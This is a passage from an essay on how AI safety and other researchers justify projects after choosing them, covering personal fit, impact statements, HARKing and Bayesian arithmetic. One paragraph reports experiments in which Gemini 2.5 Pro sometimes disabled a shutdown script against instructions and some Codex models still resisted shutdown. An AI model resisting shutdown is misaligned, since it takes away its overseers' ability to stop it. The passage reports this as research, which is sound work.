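The coincidence may sometimes have a good explanation. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* argues that it would not be surprising if people who care most about the very long-run future and people who don't recommended the same actions, though it doesn't claim that they do. A researcher could defend her choice in the same way, but she would have to explain why the things that interest her, such as neat puzzles or quick results, go along with a smaller chance of disaster.

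Lewis describes how people usually defend an old commitment. They point out that it has some benefit by the new standard, then say it is very hard to know what would be best by that standard. They don't ask whether their favourite is the best of the indirect routes, or whether its own indirect benefit is just as speculative. The researcher with the autoencoder could easily reason this way. She would say that understanding models has some value for safety and that nobody knows which safety work will turn out to matter, and then keep training her autoencoder.

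Lewis also has a check she could apply to her own work. If the new standard really is her reason for continuing, it should change which version of the work she does. He notices that people who defend animal welfare charities for their effects on the far future usually recommend the same charities they would recommend for the animals' sake. If she is training autoencoders for safety, she should probably choose different models, behaviours and experiments from a colleague who just likes autoencoders.

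Lewis sees the same pattern in careers. He observes that people who chose their careers before they came across effective altruism often keep them and then give reasons why staying is best, at least for them. He includes himself, and says he is fairly confident that his decision to stay in medicine isn't really based on the merits. He doesn't count how often this happens, and he acknowledges that personal fit and what people would lose by changing course are sometimes good reasons to stay.

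### Personal fit and comparative advantage

Personal fit is how well a particular person would do a particular job. It is the best reply to Lewis, because a researcher can admit that her favourite isn't the most important project and still be right to choose it.

Suppose her favourite project has an importance of 5 and another has an importance of 10. By the formula, her favourite does more good only if she is more than twice as productive on it. If she is three times as productive, it scores 15 against 10, and if she is one and a half times as productive, it scores 7.5 against 10. In general, her productivity advantage must be greater than the ratio between the two projects' importance, so a project that is a tenth as important needs more than a tenfold advantage.

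Differences that large do exist. Someone who has worked with model internals for five years may be more than twice as productive there as in drafting regulation, which she has never tried. A twofold difference between kinds of experimental machine learning is less plausible, unless she finds one so dull that she can barely do it.

The researcher usually estimates the factor herself, and she knows which answer she wants. She also estimates the importance of both projects, so she can easily go wrong without noticing. Suppose the true importance is 5 for her favourite project and 10 for the other, and she is one and a half times as productive on her favourite. She should choose the other project, which scores 10 against 7.5. But if she rates the importance of her favourite at 6 and the other at 8, her favourite scores 9 against 8. Her productivity estimate is accurate, and each importance estimate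 is off by only 20 percent.

A mentor who has seen her do both kinds of work could make a better estimate, as long as he doesn't need help with his own project. She could also try the less familiar project for two weeks before deciding. She would learn more from that than from introspection, although almost everyone is slow at something new.

In economics, a person has a comparative advantage in a kind of work if she gives up less by doing it than the other people who could do it would. People often use the term more loosely to mean what someone is good at. The numbers in this invented example are units of equally valuable work per year.

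| | Interpretability | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 10 | 8 |
| **Ben** | 6 | 2 |

Ana is better than Ben at both interpretability and evaluations, and she is better at interpretability than at evaluations. If she does interpretability and Ben does evaluations, they produce 12 units together. If they swap, they produce 14, because Ben is nearly useless at evaluations. So Ana should do evaluations. To choose what to work on, a researcher needs to know what everyone else is doing as well as what she is best at.

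Google DeepMind's team thinks interpretability researchers have several comparative advantages, including working with a model's internals, investigating one piece of behaviour in depth, and forming and testing hypotheses when nobody knows the right answer. It uses these advantages to choose among important problems, which is a sound use of fit. The team says it is hard to know whether the field has too much or too little of the scientific mindset, though it thinks this mindset is more common in interpretability than among researchers building leading language models.

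A project can also fit a person's career by leading to a publication, a job or a good reference. MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes a mentoring programme for new safety researchers. In one stream, participants hear project pitches, can pitch their own, and are then matched with projects and mentors by their research preferences and what they want from the programme. The projects usually lead to a paper with the participant as first or joint first author, and participants often go on to work at places such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Matching people by preference is reasonable, but it means that interest and career both influence the choice of project before anyone needs a theory of impact.

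Career benefits count toward a project's impact if the researcher will use her career to do important work. Suppose she takes a project with an importance of 5 instead of 10 because it will get her a better job. She loses 5 units of impact this year. If the job lets her have 2 more units of impact in each later year, she makes up the loss during the third of those years. But she never makes it up if she keeps choosing projects for her career instead of turning to more important work once she has the job.

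### Tools and the streetlight effect

The streetlight effect is named after an old joke about a man who searches for his keys under a streetlight, though he dropped them across the road, because the light is better there. Researchers do the same when they study what their methods can measure instead of what they need to know.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay by the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, contains a possible example. Segerie thinks interpretability gets too much of the effort spent on AI safety. He says researchers first studied induction heads, which are parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern it has already seen in the text, because they were easy to study. That is his interpretation of other people's motives, and easy cases are a normal place to start a new science. Starting with an easy case becomes a problem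 if researchers go on to describe it as though they had chosen it because it mattered for safety.

Turner's account is better evidence of the effect, since he describes his own choices. In the summer of 2019 a colleague, Daniel Filan, suggested that he put together a complete picture of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people want. Turner felt uncomfortable because he wouldn't have known where many of the pieces went. He told himself that it made more sense to read more papers and let his views improve naturally, which he now calls "a rationalization, plain and simple." He kept to work with clear boundaries because proving new theorems felt good. He thinks he should have stopped working much earlier on impact measures, which are ways to discourage an AI system from causing large side effects, and on the tendency of AI systems to seek power.

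When a reader asked why he regretted the second topic, Turner said the work was more useful than nothing, but he couldn't imagine anyone looking back and calling it essential to solving alignment. A commenter found this quite easy to imagine, because others might build on his results to design systems with no incentive to seek power. The commenter had also often sent DeepMind researchers to his paper when explaining the danger. Both could be right, because work chosen for comfort can still turn out to be useful.

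His account of his motives may also be wrong. He wrote it soon after a new theory had made him more hopeful, and he noticed that he felt worse about the older approaches even though the theory gave him no specific objection to them. Someone who has just changed direction may judge the old one too harshly. But he remembers a particular conversation, the excuse he made at the time, and what he did instead, which is more detail than most accounts of motives provide.

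Searching under the light is sometimes the right decision. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the keys are in the dark and a 20 percent chance that they are under the light. If the man searches in the right place, he has a 10 percent chance of finding them in the dark and a 90 percent chance under the light. His overall chance of success is 8 percent in the dark (0.8 × 0.1) and 18 percent under the light (0.2 × 0.9), so he should search under the light. If he is 95 percent sure that the keys are in the dark, the figures become 9.5 and 4.5 percent, and he should search there instead. In either case, he would be wrong to conclude that the keys are probably under the light because he can see there.

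Google DeepMind's team accepts this kind of argument. Future models may reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. The team thinks detecting deception in such reasoning is extremely important, but finds the problem hard to study productively now because it is so unsure what these models will look like. In such cases, it usually advises waiting until there are better models to study.

A familiar tool also saves time, which matters more on a short project. Suppose a researcher would need three months to learn a different method and would then be just as good with it. On a six-month project she would have only three months left, so her old tool would give her twice as much time to do the research. On a three-year project she would have 33 months left, and the old tool would give her only about 9 percent more. Already knowing a method is therefore a much stronger reason for choosing a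 summer project than for choosing a research direction. Real expertise takes longer than three months to build, so the actual advantage is larger, but it still shrinks as projects get longer.

A tool can also appeal to researchers for reasons other than saving time. The team at Google DeepMind reports that interpretability researchers, "including ourselves", have a strong bias towards exciting and fancy techniques that often leads to poor decisions. It recommends choosing a problem where working with a model's internals seems likely to help, then trying the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve the internals.

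The team gives an example from its own work. Researchers had placed a model in a computer environment and asked it to solve a series of mathematics problems. The model learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and that it could disable the shutdown script. Sometimes it did so, even after being told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, the kind of puzzle that tempts interpretability researchers to examine a model's internals. Instead, the team read the reasoning that the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written out. The model seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. When the team changed the instructions to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resist after the same change, so the explanation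 doesn't cover every model. But for the team's question, more complex tools would have taken more work and probably added little.

### How much interest shapes the field

If many researchers choose by taste, the field should lean towards work that people enjoy. Segerie argued in 2023 that this had happened with interpretability, at least among newcomers. He counted 14 interpretability projects among the 16 completed at the end of a course run by ARENA, which trains people for technical AI safety work. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its hackathons on other subjects. Segerie said he had entered the field himself by thinking, "I have a math/ML background, how can I recycle that?" and had then gone into interpretability without asking many questions.

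Google DeepMind's team, which had recently moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, made a similar judgement in December 2025. It expects the field to do more curiosity-driven basic science than its value justifies, because many researchers find that work most appealing. The team doesn't give a count, and it is unsure whether the narrower goal of reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Its own preference for practical work might suit a company that sells AI models. The team responds that it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact as it sees fit, and that people outside AI companies have argued for much the same approach.

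ARENA has published newer figures, but they show which parts of its course people enjoyed most, while Segerie's count shows what people chose to work on. In the course of January and February 2026, 15 of 29 participants named interpretability as their favourite part of the curriculum and 4 named evaluations, according to ARENA's impact report. ARENA reported that in the next course, in May and June 2026, 9 of 26 named interpretability, 8 named reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it) and 1 named evaluations. Interpretability's share fell from about half to about a third, but this could easily be chance in groups this small.

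Interpretability was the most popular subject in both courses, but participants on average rated their ability at the end higher in evaluations (7.9 and 7.3 out of 10) than in interpretability (7.0 and about 6.4). This is a reason not to treat enthusiasm as a measure of fit, though it doesn't prove that participants would do better work in evaluations. They may have found the evaluations material easier, since those in the later course thought they could have learned it alone in 1.3 weeks, compared with 2.4 for interpretability.

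The teaching may also explain some of the enthusiasm for interpretability. ARENA's founder works on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and participants in the later course often found the evaluation exercises less polished than those from earlier weeks. One participant asked whether the course should put less emphasis on interpretability now that the industry's priorities are changing. Job concerns like this could lead the field away from interpretability, which it may have taken up as a matter of taste.

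These figures can't show why any one person chose a project. Each of the 14 interpretability projects that Segerie counted could have been chosen because of a careful theory of impact, because a mentor had a spare idea, or because a deadline ruled out anything requiring a large model. Even if we knew that half were chosen by taste, we wouldn't know which ones. The figures also can't show that the field does too much interpretability unless someone first works out how much it should do.

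We could learn more about groups from a better survey, though still not about individuals. Lewis suggests comparing people by which of two ideas they met first. If people who got to know the opera before they thought about human welfare are much more likely to call the opera the best cause than people who did the reverse, at least one group is biased. ARENA already surveys its participants at the start and end of each course, so it could ask whether they learned interpretability before or after they became worried about AI, and which kind of safety work they now think matters most.

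Lewis also considers the defence that insiders favour their own subject because they know more about it. He proposes checking whether insiders are better than others at predicting how expert opinion will change, and whether the best thinkers tend to move into the subject or out of it. Someone could apply both checks to interpretability, but the second would need care, since people also change subjects to follow jobs.

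## Impact statements written for funders, training programmes and conferences

Many researchers write a theory of impact because someone requires one. Funders often ask for it before they pay for a project, and some machine learning conferences ask for something similar before they publish the results. Researchers have usually picked a project before they open the form, since they need one to apply with. Unless they chose it by working back from an outcome, they have to come up with a reason for doing it in the days before the deadline.

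Suppose the researcher with the autoencoder applies for a grant. She has written that better understanding of model internals will help make advanced AI safe, and she realises a reviewer will find this thin. She changes it to "Our autoencoders will let developers detect deception in AI models before release." The new sentence names a decision-maker, a use and a harm. But she hasn't spoken to any developer, and she will run the same experiments on the same model.

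An applicant may privately think there is a one in twenty chance that a developer will ever use her work. If she writes that down, she will look worse than a rival who leaves out the odds. The reviewer sees only the confidence each applicant expresses, so every applicant has a reason to sound sure.

### From persuading a reader to persuading oneself

At first she may know that the sentence is a sales pitch, in which case she is exaggerating rather than rationalizing. She could come to believe it later. If she wins the grant, she will repeat the sentence in progress reports and talks, to people who have little reason to challenge it. After a year or two she may remember it as the reason she began.

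In experiments, arguing for a position has changed what people believe. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign each team a side at random. The debaters' factual beliefs moved towards the side they had to argue, and they became more confident in it. Because the sides were random, the debaters can't simply have been arguing for what they already thought. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing arguments from both sides and when the reward for accurate beliefs was ten times larger.

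A grant applicant repeats her case for much longer than a debater does, and her income may depend on it. But she also knows far more about her project than a debater knows about the motion, so she may be harder to persuade of her own case. The debating study shows that people can come to believe a case they argue, but not how often this happens to grant applicants.

### What academics said about their own statements

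From 2009, the UK's research councils, the public bodies that fund university research, asked applicants for a "Pathways to Impact" plan. According to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*, this was a two-page account of how the applicant would engage with people outside universities and bring about change there. Applicants also had 4,000 characters to describe who would benefit and how. The Australian Research Council also required a short impact statement.

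Jenn Chubb, then a doctoral student at the University of York, asked academics in both countries what they thought of these documents. Chubb and Watermeyer (2017), in *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, analysed interviews with 50 of them. According to Times Higher Education's *Academics 'regularly lie to get research grants'* (2016), all 50 were senior academics at two research-intensive universities, one in each country. All had written impact statements, and some had also reviewed them. Reed and Chubb (2018), in *Interrogate your reasons for engaging in impact*, date the interviews to 2011–2013, when the British requirement was only a few years old.

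Many of the academics Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed described their own impact statements as "charades" or "made-up stories". In their 2016 paper, *Impact sensationalism*, a British professor says of such claims, "Would I believe it? No, would it help me get the money – yes." Another says, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." An Australian professor thought that anyone too ethical to embellish would soon be in trouble with the head of department. In an article for The Conversation about the same interviews, *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, Chubb and Watermeyer report that the pressure was worst in fields with few obvious uses, such as theoretical physics and literary theory.

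The UK councils told applicants who saw no route to impact to use the space to explain why, but expected this in only a "few exceptions". Interviewees disagreed about whether impact was a deciding factor when they assessed grants. An applicant who doesn't know whether reviewers count impact risks little by exaggerating it, and may lose the grant by admitting there is none.

These interviews are good evidence that some academics exaggerate knowingly, because people rarely admit to this kind of fault if they don't have it. They can't show how common it is, because both universities were research-intensive, the sample was small, and the most sweeping remarks were about other people. Chubb and Watermeyer's account also rests on what people said about their statements, not on a comparison of the statements with what later happened. The two researchers complained that press headlines elaborated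 on their findings.

Interviews are also likely to miss rationalization, because a professor who has talked himself into believing his impact statement will tell the interviewer that it is accurate. One interviewee, an Australian lecturer, said that colleagues were telling a good story about how their work might fit into a bigger picture: "it's not telling lies. It's just maybe being imaginative." Someone who thinks of exaggeration this way may find it easier to come to believe the story.

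### What became of Pathways to Impact

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which now includes the research councils, decided in December 2019 to drop the separate plan and summary, and applicants stopped having to write them on 1 March 2020. UKRI's *Pathways to Impact* notice gives two reasons, reducing bureaucracy and wanting impact to be "truly embedded" throughout applications. The government described the old rule as a requirement to forecast precisely the long-term benefits of unpredictable projects, a description that a writer in Research Professional News did not recognise. Going by Manchester's account, the critic has a point, since the plan was mainly about what applicants would do to reach people who might use the research.

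The University of Cambridge (2020) told its staff that impact was still part of UKRI's assessment criteria and that they should now cover it in the case for support, the main part of the application. Two years later, UKRI was consulting on the role of impact in proposals and planned to write a new guide.

Removing the separate impact statement could make applicants' accounts of impact better or worse. An applicant who has to explain impact alongside her experiments may notice that the two don't fit, which is easy to miss when she writes a separate attachment at the end. Watermeyer told Times Higher Education that people already thought of the statements as an "afterthought". But without a separate document, an applicant can scatter a few hopeful phrases through the case, and a reviewer has no single place to look for what is missing. To learn which happened, someone would have to compare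 applications from before and after March 2020.

### Machine learning papers before and after a requirement

Machine learning offers a rough comparison between what researchers write when nobody asks about impact and what they write when someone does. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The papers came from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, before NeurIPS required any statement. The team judged how far each paper tied its project to a need in society:

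| How the paper treated a societal need | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Did not mention one | 68% |
| Mentioned one without explaining the connection | 17% |
| Explained the connection to some extent | 11% |
| Explained it rigorously | 4% |

Of the 32 papers that mentioned a need, 17 didn't explain how the work would serve it. Most references to real-world use came in the introduction, and authors rarely returned to them. They may have added the need late, or had a sincere reason and a tight page limit. The 68 papers that mentioned no need weren't at fault for that, since many of their authors said they aimed to solve a technical problem for other researchers.

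In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. The organisers wanted authors to discuss harms as well as benefits, so these were not quite theories of impact, but authors were again explaining the consequences of a project they had already carried out. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 of them. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10 percent of authors in effect opted out. The organisers had said that authors with very theoretical papers could write "not applicable", yet three quarters of the theory papers included some kind of statement. Ashurst and colleagues take this as a sign of reflection, and it may also show that people tend to fill in a section when they are given one.

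*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers. Most of those who had submitted to NeurIPS spent under two hours on their broader impact statement. More than three quarters believed that reviewers ignored it, and one respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said the thinking it required was the most valuable part. The survey recruited participants online, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

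Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. Some authors described only benefits, and others gave a paragraph of benefits with a brief warning near the end. Efficiency came up in 30 percent of the statements, often with no explanation of who would benefit from a faster method. Across the whole set, Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" per statement, though they call this a crude measure. They suggest that some authors confused the task with grant applications, where funders often want to hear about benefits.

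Some authors took the impact statement seriously. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions, so they could report research they had done instead of making up an answer at the end.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asked whether authors had discussed negative impacts. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) reports that the checklist encouraged a statement without requiring one. ICML later began requiring a statement, but it also gave authors a ready-made one for papers with little to discuss. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (Jessica Hullman, 2024) quotes the ready-made statement's claim that the work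 has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here." This text contains nothing about the research, so an author can paste it into any paper.

Recent checklist answers can be just as short. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) answers that the research aims at a positive impact and points to the sections that explain it. *A Theory of Machine Learning* (2024) answers that such abstract work is unlikely to have any societal impact, good or bad. This is a good answer, and conferences get more like it if they make clear that it won't count against a paper. A funder who pays for research because of its impact can't promise that.

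Hullman would rather authors discussed impact in the related work section and cited people who have studied the possible harms. Researchers often write that section early, so they might still have time to change direction. A commenter replied that authors would copy the same few citations from one another, and proposed letting a random half of NeurIPS papers leave out the statement, then checking a year later whether those papers' effects on society look any worse. The effects of a single paper would be very hard to measure, but a similar trial could at least test whether authors who must write a statement early change their projects more often.

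### What AI safety researchers have to write

Some requirements in AI safety are much more specific. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, 2022) proposed a worksheet, the x-risk sheet, for authors to fill in about their own papers ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction). Authors explain how the work is meant to reduce the risk, which dangers it affects directly or indirectly, and in what future scenario it could prevent a large and sudden loss of life. They mark possible weaknesses, such as reliance on strong assumptions, explain why the work improves safety more than it improves general AI capabilities, and describe a way it might make things worse.

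The autoencoder researcher couldn't fill in this sheet with her original sentence. She would have to pick a danger, such as deception, and invent a scenario, but she could do that in an afternoon without changing her project. The sheet has no questions about who would use the result or what finding would lead her to stop.

Funders differ in how much writing they ask for. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical research, and applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. That left little room for a theory of impact, though the funder had already partly supplied one by choosing the areas. This saved applicants from having to invent a reason for their work, but a researcher whose favourite method fell within a listed area could easily adopt the funder's reason for that area without asking whether it applied to her project.

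Manifund, a website where people publicly raise money for projects, has asked applicants for the most likely causes and outcomes of failure. The question is useful because a good answer, such as "developers may not want our detector", shows reviewers which assumptions to check.

Training programmes have a different problem, because many applicants don't have a project yet. In the MATS stream described earlier, participants choose one after they arrive. A theory of impact in such an application may describe a project the applicant will never do, so it mostly shows how she thinks. Some mentors assess applicants' research work instead. In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had applicants to his MATS stream spend up to 20 hours on a small interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they found. This is probably a better test of research skill than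 an impact statement, but applicants can choose the problem entirely by taste.

### Can reviewers spot a weak case?

The usual defence of required statements is that they let other people examine the researcher's reasoning and reject it. When the Australian interviews caused a stir, Aidan Byrne, a former chief executive of the Australian Research Council, said that a small number of proposals had gone too far but that most were accurate. He said expert reviewers were good at telling plausible claims from fictitious ones. Byrne had run the system he was defending, and he could only know about the exaggerations that someone had caught. Still, the basic point is sound, because nobody can criticise reasoning that the researcher never states.

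An impact statement is more useful to reviewers when it is hard to write a convincing one for a project with no real route to impact. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants have a real route and all 40 describe it convincingly. If reviewers see through 40 of the other 60, then 60 convincing statements remain, and two thirds of those applicants have a real route. If reviewers see through only 6, then 94 remain, and 43 percent have a real route. Reviewers have then learned almost nothing from the statements, because they already knew that 40 percent of applicants had a real route. Language models can now write a fluent statement for any applicant, which probably brings reviewers closer to the second case.

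Reviewers also tend to be experts in the applicant's method but not in its use. Someone who trains autoencoders can tell whether the researcher will manage to train hers, but may not know how a developer decides to release a model. Someone who works on those decisions could tell within minutes whether her detector would matter. A funder could get some of this benefit by requiring applicants to name a person who wants the result, so that reviewers can contact that person.

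## Whether a reason found afterwards is a worse reason

A reviewer who learns that an applicant wrote her theory of impact after choosing her project may want to mark the theory down. The applicant can reply that a theory of impact is an argument, and that when she wrote it doesn't affect whether its steps hold. Philosophers of science have had much the same dispute for centuries, about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for explaining one already known.

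### The argument that timing doesn't matter

Marking the applicant down for finding a reason after choosing the research looks like the genetic fallacy that Lewis warned against, which is rejecting a claim because of its origin. Suppose a chemist works on a malaria drug because the laboratory is a short walk from her flat. Whether the drug works depends on what it does to the parasite, not on why she chose the project.

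In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave this idea its standard form by separating the context of discovery from the context of justification. Discovery is how a person came to think of something, a question for psychologists, and justification is how she would defend it to other people, a question of logic and evidence. How and when a researcher thought of her pathway, even if it was an hour before a deadline, belongs to discovery.

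The argument is strongest when everything else is equal. If two researchers run identical projects and submit identical theories of impact, one written before the work began and one after, the projects will do the same amount of good, so it seems arbitrary to fund one and reject the other.

This holds only if nothing goes wrong. If the developer who was going to use the result loses interest, a researcher who chose the project for that use is more likely to stop than one who chose it because she likes the method. A funder pays for a researcher's later decisions as well as her plan, so it has some reason to care why she chose the project.

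The argument also assumes that the reader can check every step. The clever arguer in Yudkowsky's story of the two boxes listed only true signs, and a reader who already knew all the signs could ignore him and weigh them herself. A reader who has only his list needs to know how he chose the signs. Most reviewers of theories of impact are in this second position, because they see the pathway the applicant wrote down and none of those the applicant considered and dropped.

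### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers say a theory predicts an observation if nobody used that observation to build the theory, and accommodates it if somebody did. Some think only predictions support a theory, and others think the difference never matters. Many take a middle position, that successful prediction is usually a sign of something else that matters.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that the main risk of accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already seen, is overfitting. This means fitting the accidents in the data along with the pattern. Suppose a teacher plots hours of study against exam marks for ten pupils. A straight line will pass near most of the points. A complicated curve can pass through all ten, including the one for a pupil who had a cold, but it will probably do worse than the line at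 predicting an eleventh pupil's mark. Someone who draws the line before seeing the marks can't overfit them. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when people do nothing to guard against overfitting. A teacher who refuses to use complicated curves, or who sets aside three pupils and checks the line against them, can safely look at the marks first.

A theory of impact can overfit a project. The researcher with the autoencoder might write that developers need a catalogue of the parts in the middle layer of one small, freely available model, which is what she has made. The theory fits her project perfectly because she started with the catalogue and then worked out who could want it. She could guard against this by checking the theory against something she didn't use to write it, such as a developer's own list of what the company lacks.

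The psychologist Norbert Kerr named a related fault in *HARKing* (1998). He defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand, so a researcher commits it only if she hides the order of events. Kerr cited survey data suggesting that at least some forms of HARKing are common and that scientists widely think them inappropriate. He suspected that HARKing does more harm than good but conceded that the question was complex and still open.

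*State of the field*, a review of the philosophical debate, considers a scientist who falsely claims to have predicted a result she had already seen. It quotes the philosopher Gardner, who compared this to fabricating data. According to the review, her lie weakens her evidence only if predicting a result supports a theory more than accommodating a known one does. Otherwise, the lie is irrelevant to the strength of her evidence.

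Lying about when a theory of impact was written matters to readers. If they believe the theory came first, they will assume that the researcher compared several projects and that this one did best. If they know it came later, they can ask how many other pathways to impact she tried before she found one that sounded good.

### When looking first works better

Rubin, a psychologist who writes about research methods, is one of the main critics of the case against HARKing. In a 2017 paper he separated three practices called HARKing: building a hypothesis from the results, finding an existing hypothesis in the literature after seeing the results, and leaving out a hypothesis that failed. He argued that each does harm only under certain conditions.

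All three have counterparts in theories of impact. If a researcher borrows a pathway from a list by someone who had never heard of her project, she can't have tailored it, but she can still pick the one that makes her project look best. Leaving out the pathways that failed seems the most harmful of the three, because the reader then can't tell how long she searched.

Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, argues in *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (2025) that looking at the data first is often the better method. In the paper's model, a researcher must pick one idea from many, such as a strategy for trading shares. Each idea has a true quality, which nobody can observe, and a measured quality, which is the true quality plus a chance error. A researcher who theorizes first picks at random from the ideas that her theory allows. One who looks at the data first picks whichever of them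 has the highest measured quality, then writes a theory to explain why it is good.

Suppose her theory allows 100 ideas, and that true quality and measurement error both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The idea with the best measurement will score about 3.5 on average, but its true quality will be only about 1.8 because half of its score is luck. The researcher who looked first has therefore overestimated her idea by a factor of two, but it is still much better on average than an idea picked at random, which has an average true quality of 0.

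Chen adds that theorizing first may not prevent the exaggeration. If researchers write up all 100 ideas but readers notice only the most impressive result, the readers have made the same selection.

So far the model treats all theories as equally good. When Chen lets them differ, there is a benefit to making people choose an idea before they see the data. A good theory points its author to the better ideas, and a bad one doesn't. If everyone has to choose first, people with bad theories will mostly get unimpressive results that nobody publishes. Chen calls this Darwinian Learning. If everyone may look first, someone with a bad theory has more ideas to pick from, so she is more likely to find one that looks impressive by luck. The benefit of letting people look first is Statistical Learning, which is the improvement in their ideas when they can see the data.

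Which benefit is larger depends on the case. In one simulation, half of the theories were good enough to single out the best 2 ideas in 100, the other half were useless, and the data were mostly noise. Looking at the data first then lowered the true quality of the published ideas by 30 percent. When the good theories could rule out only the worst 75 percent of ideas, the two methods tied, and with weaker theories, looking first was better. Looking first was also better with better data, once the measurements were spread about 1.75 times as widely as noise alone would spread them. Chen estimates that this ratio is about 3 in stock market research.

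Chen concludes from this that economists should usually theorize after the fact, and even that they shouldn't follow analysis plans they wrote in advance. His conclusion depends on somebody eventually testing the chosen idea on new data. If nobody does, he says, the theories might as well be fairy tales. He also concedes that his model omits a benefit of prediction contests, which let outsiders see who was right without trusting expert reviewers.

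Theories of impact in AI safety mostly fail Chen's condition. A share-trading strategy can be checked against next year's return, but there will be no such measure for a detector meant to catch deception in AI systems that don't exist yet. A researcher can learn from her results whether her autoencoder found parts that people can name, but very little about whether a disaster has become less likely. As data about impact, those results are close to pure noise, and in the model theorizing first does better when data are that noisy. But Darwinian Learning needs outcomes too, because a bad theory drops out only when its author has to show a result and can't. If a theory of impact is never tested, it makes little difference to anyone's knowledge whether the researcher wrote it before or after choosing the research.

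### How far choosing a project is like forming a hypothesis

A researcher who has already chosen her project adjusts the theory of impact until the project looks worthwhile, just as a scientist who accommodates data adjusts a theory until it fits them. The match is unsurprising in both cases, so it is weak evidence.

The comparison with a hypothesis also fails because testing can show whether each step in a theory of impact is true, but not whether the project is better than the other things a person could do. Every step may be true and the project may still be the wrong one to choose.

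The benefits of several pathways to impact can also add up, whereas rival hypotheses tend to exclude one another. If a physicist thinks of five explanations for a strange reading, probably at most one is right, and each new one should make her less sure of the rest. But a detector with five real uses will do more good than if it had only one, so a researcher who lists several pathways isn't necessarily fishing for one that sounds good.

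A late reason can also be good enough for finishing a project but not for starting it. Suppose a project takes six months and will be worth 6 units of impact once finished, while the researcher could have produced 2 units a month on something else. Choosing it was a mistake, because she gave up 12 units to get 6. But if she discovers this with one month left, she should finish, since that month will produce 6 units instead of 2. Her reason to finish is how little work remains, not how much she has done, so she isn't committing the sunk cost fallacy. The same theory of impact would be a bad reason to start a similar project.

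### What a search does to the evidence

A reader can work out roughly how much a search for reasons should lower his confidence. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a researcher has to name one pathway before she chooses her project, and a reader then judges whether it is plausible. He finds it plausible for 60 percent of useful projects and 20 percent of useless ones. A useful project is therefore three times as likely as a useless one to have a pathway he finds plausible, which gives a likelihood ratio of three. If he initially thought one project in four was useful, a plausible pathway should raise his estimate to 50 percent.

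Now suppose the researcher chooses her project first and may then try 19 pathways, the number Neel Nanda once listed for interpretability. She tells the reader about one that sounds plausible and leaves out the rest. If the project is useless, the chance that all 19 sound implausible is 0.8¹⁹, or 1.4 percent, so she will find at least one plausible pathway 98.6 percent of the time. If it is useful, she will practically always find one. The likelihood ratio is now 1 ÷ 0.986, or about 1.01.

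| Pathways the researcher may try | Useful projects with a plausible one | Useless projects with a plausible one | Likelihood ratio | Reader's estimate that the project is useful (25% at first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 3.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 84% | 36% | 2.33 | 44% |
| 5 | 99% | 67% | 1.47 | 33% |
| 10 | 100% | 89% | 1.12 | 27% |
| 19 | 100% | 98.6% | 1.01 | 25% |

With five pathways to choose from, most of the value has already gone.

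These figures hold only if the pathways are independent, meaning that once we know whether a project is useful, learning that one pathway sounds plausible tells us nothing about the others. Real pathways overlap. Many of those for interpretability depend on the assumption that its methods will still work on much more capable models, and a reader who doubts this will doubt all of them. If all 19 always sounded plausible or implausible together, searching through them would be no different from trying one, and the ratio would stay at 3. If there were four independent groups, and the pathways within each group always sounded plausible or implausible together, the ratio would be about 1.65 (97.4 percent against 59.0 percent). So a search probably weakens the evidence less than the table shows, but it still weakens it a lot.

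The researcher can also avoid most of the loss by reporting the whole search. Each plausible pathway multiplies the ratio by 3 (60 ÷ 20), and each implausible one multiplies it by a half (40 ÷ 80). If she says that she tried 19 and that 8 held up, the ratio is 3⁸ × 0.5¹¹, or about 3.2, which is slightly better than one plausible pathway named in advance. If only 4 held up, which is about what a useless project would produce, the ratio is far below 1 and the reader should be nearly certain that the project is useless. In both cases she could have written the same persuasive paragraph about her best pathway. (Overlap between pathways makes these figures less extreme too.)

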